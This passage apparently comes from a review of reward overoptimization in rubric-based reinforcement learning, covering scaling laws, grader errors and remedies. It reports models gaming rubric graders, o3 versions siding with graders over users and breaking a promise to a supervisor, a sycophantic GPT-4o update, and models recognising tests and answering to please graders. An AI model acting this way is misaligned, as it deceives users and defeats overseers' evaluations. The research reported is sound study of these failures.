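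These values make the arithmetic easy, but best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. Reinforcement learning, which Gunjal and colleagues used, can move a model much further from its starting point. Its curve follows a different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with its own values of *a* and *b*, and both the rise and the fall require more KL divergence.

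Random errors alone can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for errors that happen to raise the score, so on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, but true quality still rises. For it to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, such as a bias that grows as answers become more extreme.

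Later studies support the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning form also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Developers with little data should therefore stop optimizing early. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent. The law fitted their experiments closely, though these again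 used a large reward model in place of people.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They derived a formula for gentle optimisation with one term in *d* and another in *d*², like the best-of-n law, and it predicted the human ratings well. But they tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers reaches 0.19. Their human ratings confirm the initial rise, but the evidence for the peak and the decline still comes mostly from models judging models.

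### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The same rise and fall occurs with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the model was tested on HealthBench-Hard and graded by both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test climbed to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. If Claude were simply a stricter grader, its scores would be lower, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

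A rising score can mislead because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed much more often with a panel of three leading models. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria each model had just begun to satisfy according to its grader, and calculated how many of these all three panel members rejected:

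| Grader in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the apparent new progress was grader error. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

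The panel then compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader with the model it had started from. With the rubric in front of them, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. They also rated particular qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
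| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. The same gap would let an answer about a heart attack get full marks while recommending a dangerous dose of blood pressure tablets.

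All the judges here are language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. But model judges are known to favour long answers, so that bias wouldn't explain why these judges preferred the starting model's shorter ones.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) got around not knowing the true quality of answers by planting a bias in the grader. They added a bonus to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Since they recorded the score with and without the bonus, they could see when the model began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. In the worst medical case, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 percent, while training without the planted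 bias raised it to 47.4 percent. Models learned to exploit a bias sooner when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers.

### Learning what the grader wants

In the experiments so far, a model could have picked up habits that happen to score well without representing the grader at all. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards poses a different problem. It would behave just like a model that serves its users as long as the grader rewards what users want, so evaluators couldn't distinguish the two by their good scores.

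*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test whether a model is following its grader's preferences or its users'. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If both copies then write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model is following the grader. The test mostly gave the right answer for models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party.

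They applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. Results changed little between versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

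Another experiment put honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

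In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore broke its promise most often when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty but its grader didn't reward it. It had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

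These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and their training wasn't specifically rubric-based. The result still matters for rubrics because a rubric-based reward also comes from a grader whose preferences a model could learn to predict. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. In one coding test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained this way shifted by 86. With the same kind of training, the shift in Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, rose from 2 points to 15.

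More varied training may not reduce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests the hypothesis that variety could even favour it, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a narrow habit helps on only a few.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Replacing the grader with users' own reactions doesn't solve the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went too far to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety concern, including for people's mental health, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

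The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the tone users complained about arose partly because training had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" that users can give an answer. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

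A thumbs up, like a click on a sensational headline, records how someone feels before they have acted on the advice or found out that it was wrong. Once developers have trained a system to attract favorable reactions, those reactions are no longer an independent check on it. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs up and how much from other parts of the update.

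### How much the remedies help

A better grader has one of the largest measured effects. In a separate comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on medical prompts and 1.65 on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. Better grading reduced the harm but couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. It also costs more, because the grader has to score every answer at every training step.

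Limiting how far the model moves from the starting model takes less work. Developers often do this by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model.

Changing the criteria during training makes any one of them less profitable to exploit. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every step, always using the same selection for all answers to a prompt so that their scores stayed comparable. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

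| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't eliminate it. On science questions, it prevented up to 7 points of loss late in training, while stopping ordinary training at its peak would have prevented 17. The peak is probably slightly overstated, because it is the best of about 30 measurements. Stopping in time still looks more effective, though, and the two methods can be combined.

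Other methods rewrite the criteria. Fan and Yoon's system uses the model's recent answers to revise vague criteria. Each revision must keep the original requirement and agree better with a separate set of reference judgments than the original did. The grader gives credit only if it finds the required content in the answer and evidence to support it. Compared with ordinary rubric-based training, the system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points, but raised HealthBench-Hard scores by only about 3. It also includes a separate quiz on each answer's facts, so these gains don't show how much the revisions contributed.

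*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubrics only when scores stop distinguishing between answers. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule in all eight of the paper's tasks. Timing matters because GRPO learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from the rubric score when every answer gets full marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that this happened often, partly because its grader could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct.

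Rewriting criteria during training, like Google's revisions, usually responds to a trick only after someone has used it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to prevent this by simulating how a model might exploit a rubric and repairing the rubric before training starts. Changing the criteria partway through also makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare, so developers need a fixed test too.

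That test can use rubrics that the developers keep out of training, but new rubrics alone are not enough. Yang and colleagues' model was never trained on HealthBench-Hard, yet its score there kept rising when GPT-4o-mini graded it. The decline appeared only with the second grader. A second grader isn't enough either if its rubric has the same gaps, as the panel's 85.8 percent preference for the worse model shows. Mahmoud and colleagues found that problem by having the judges compare answers without a rubric.

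Developers can use separate graders and unseen rubrics to decide when to stop training, though these checks don't improve the model themselves. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training grader's score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. With the weaker grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A panel of leading models is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper signal, which measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

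A separate grader is a weaker safeguard against a model that has learned to look for graders. Højmark and colleagues describe cases where models recognised that a choice between users and a grader was a test, and sided with users for that reason. One model explained that it should choose users because graders would reward that.
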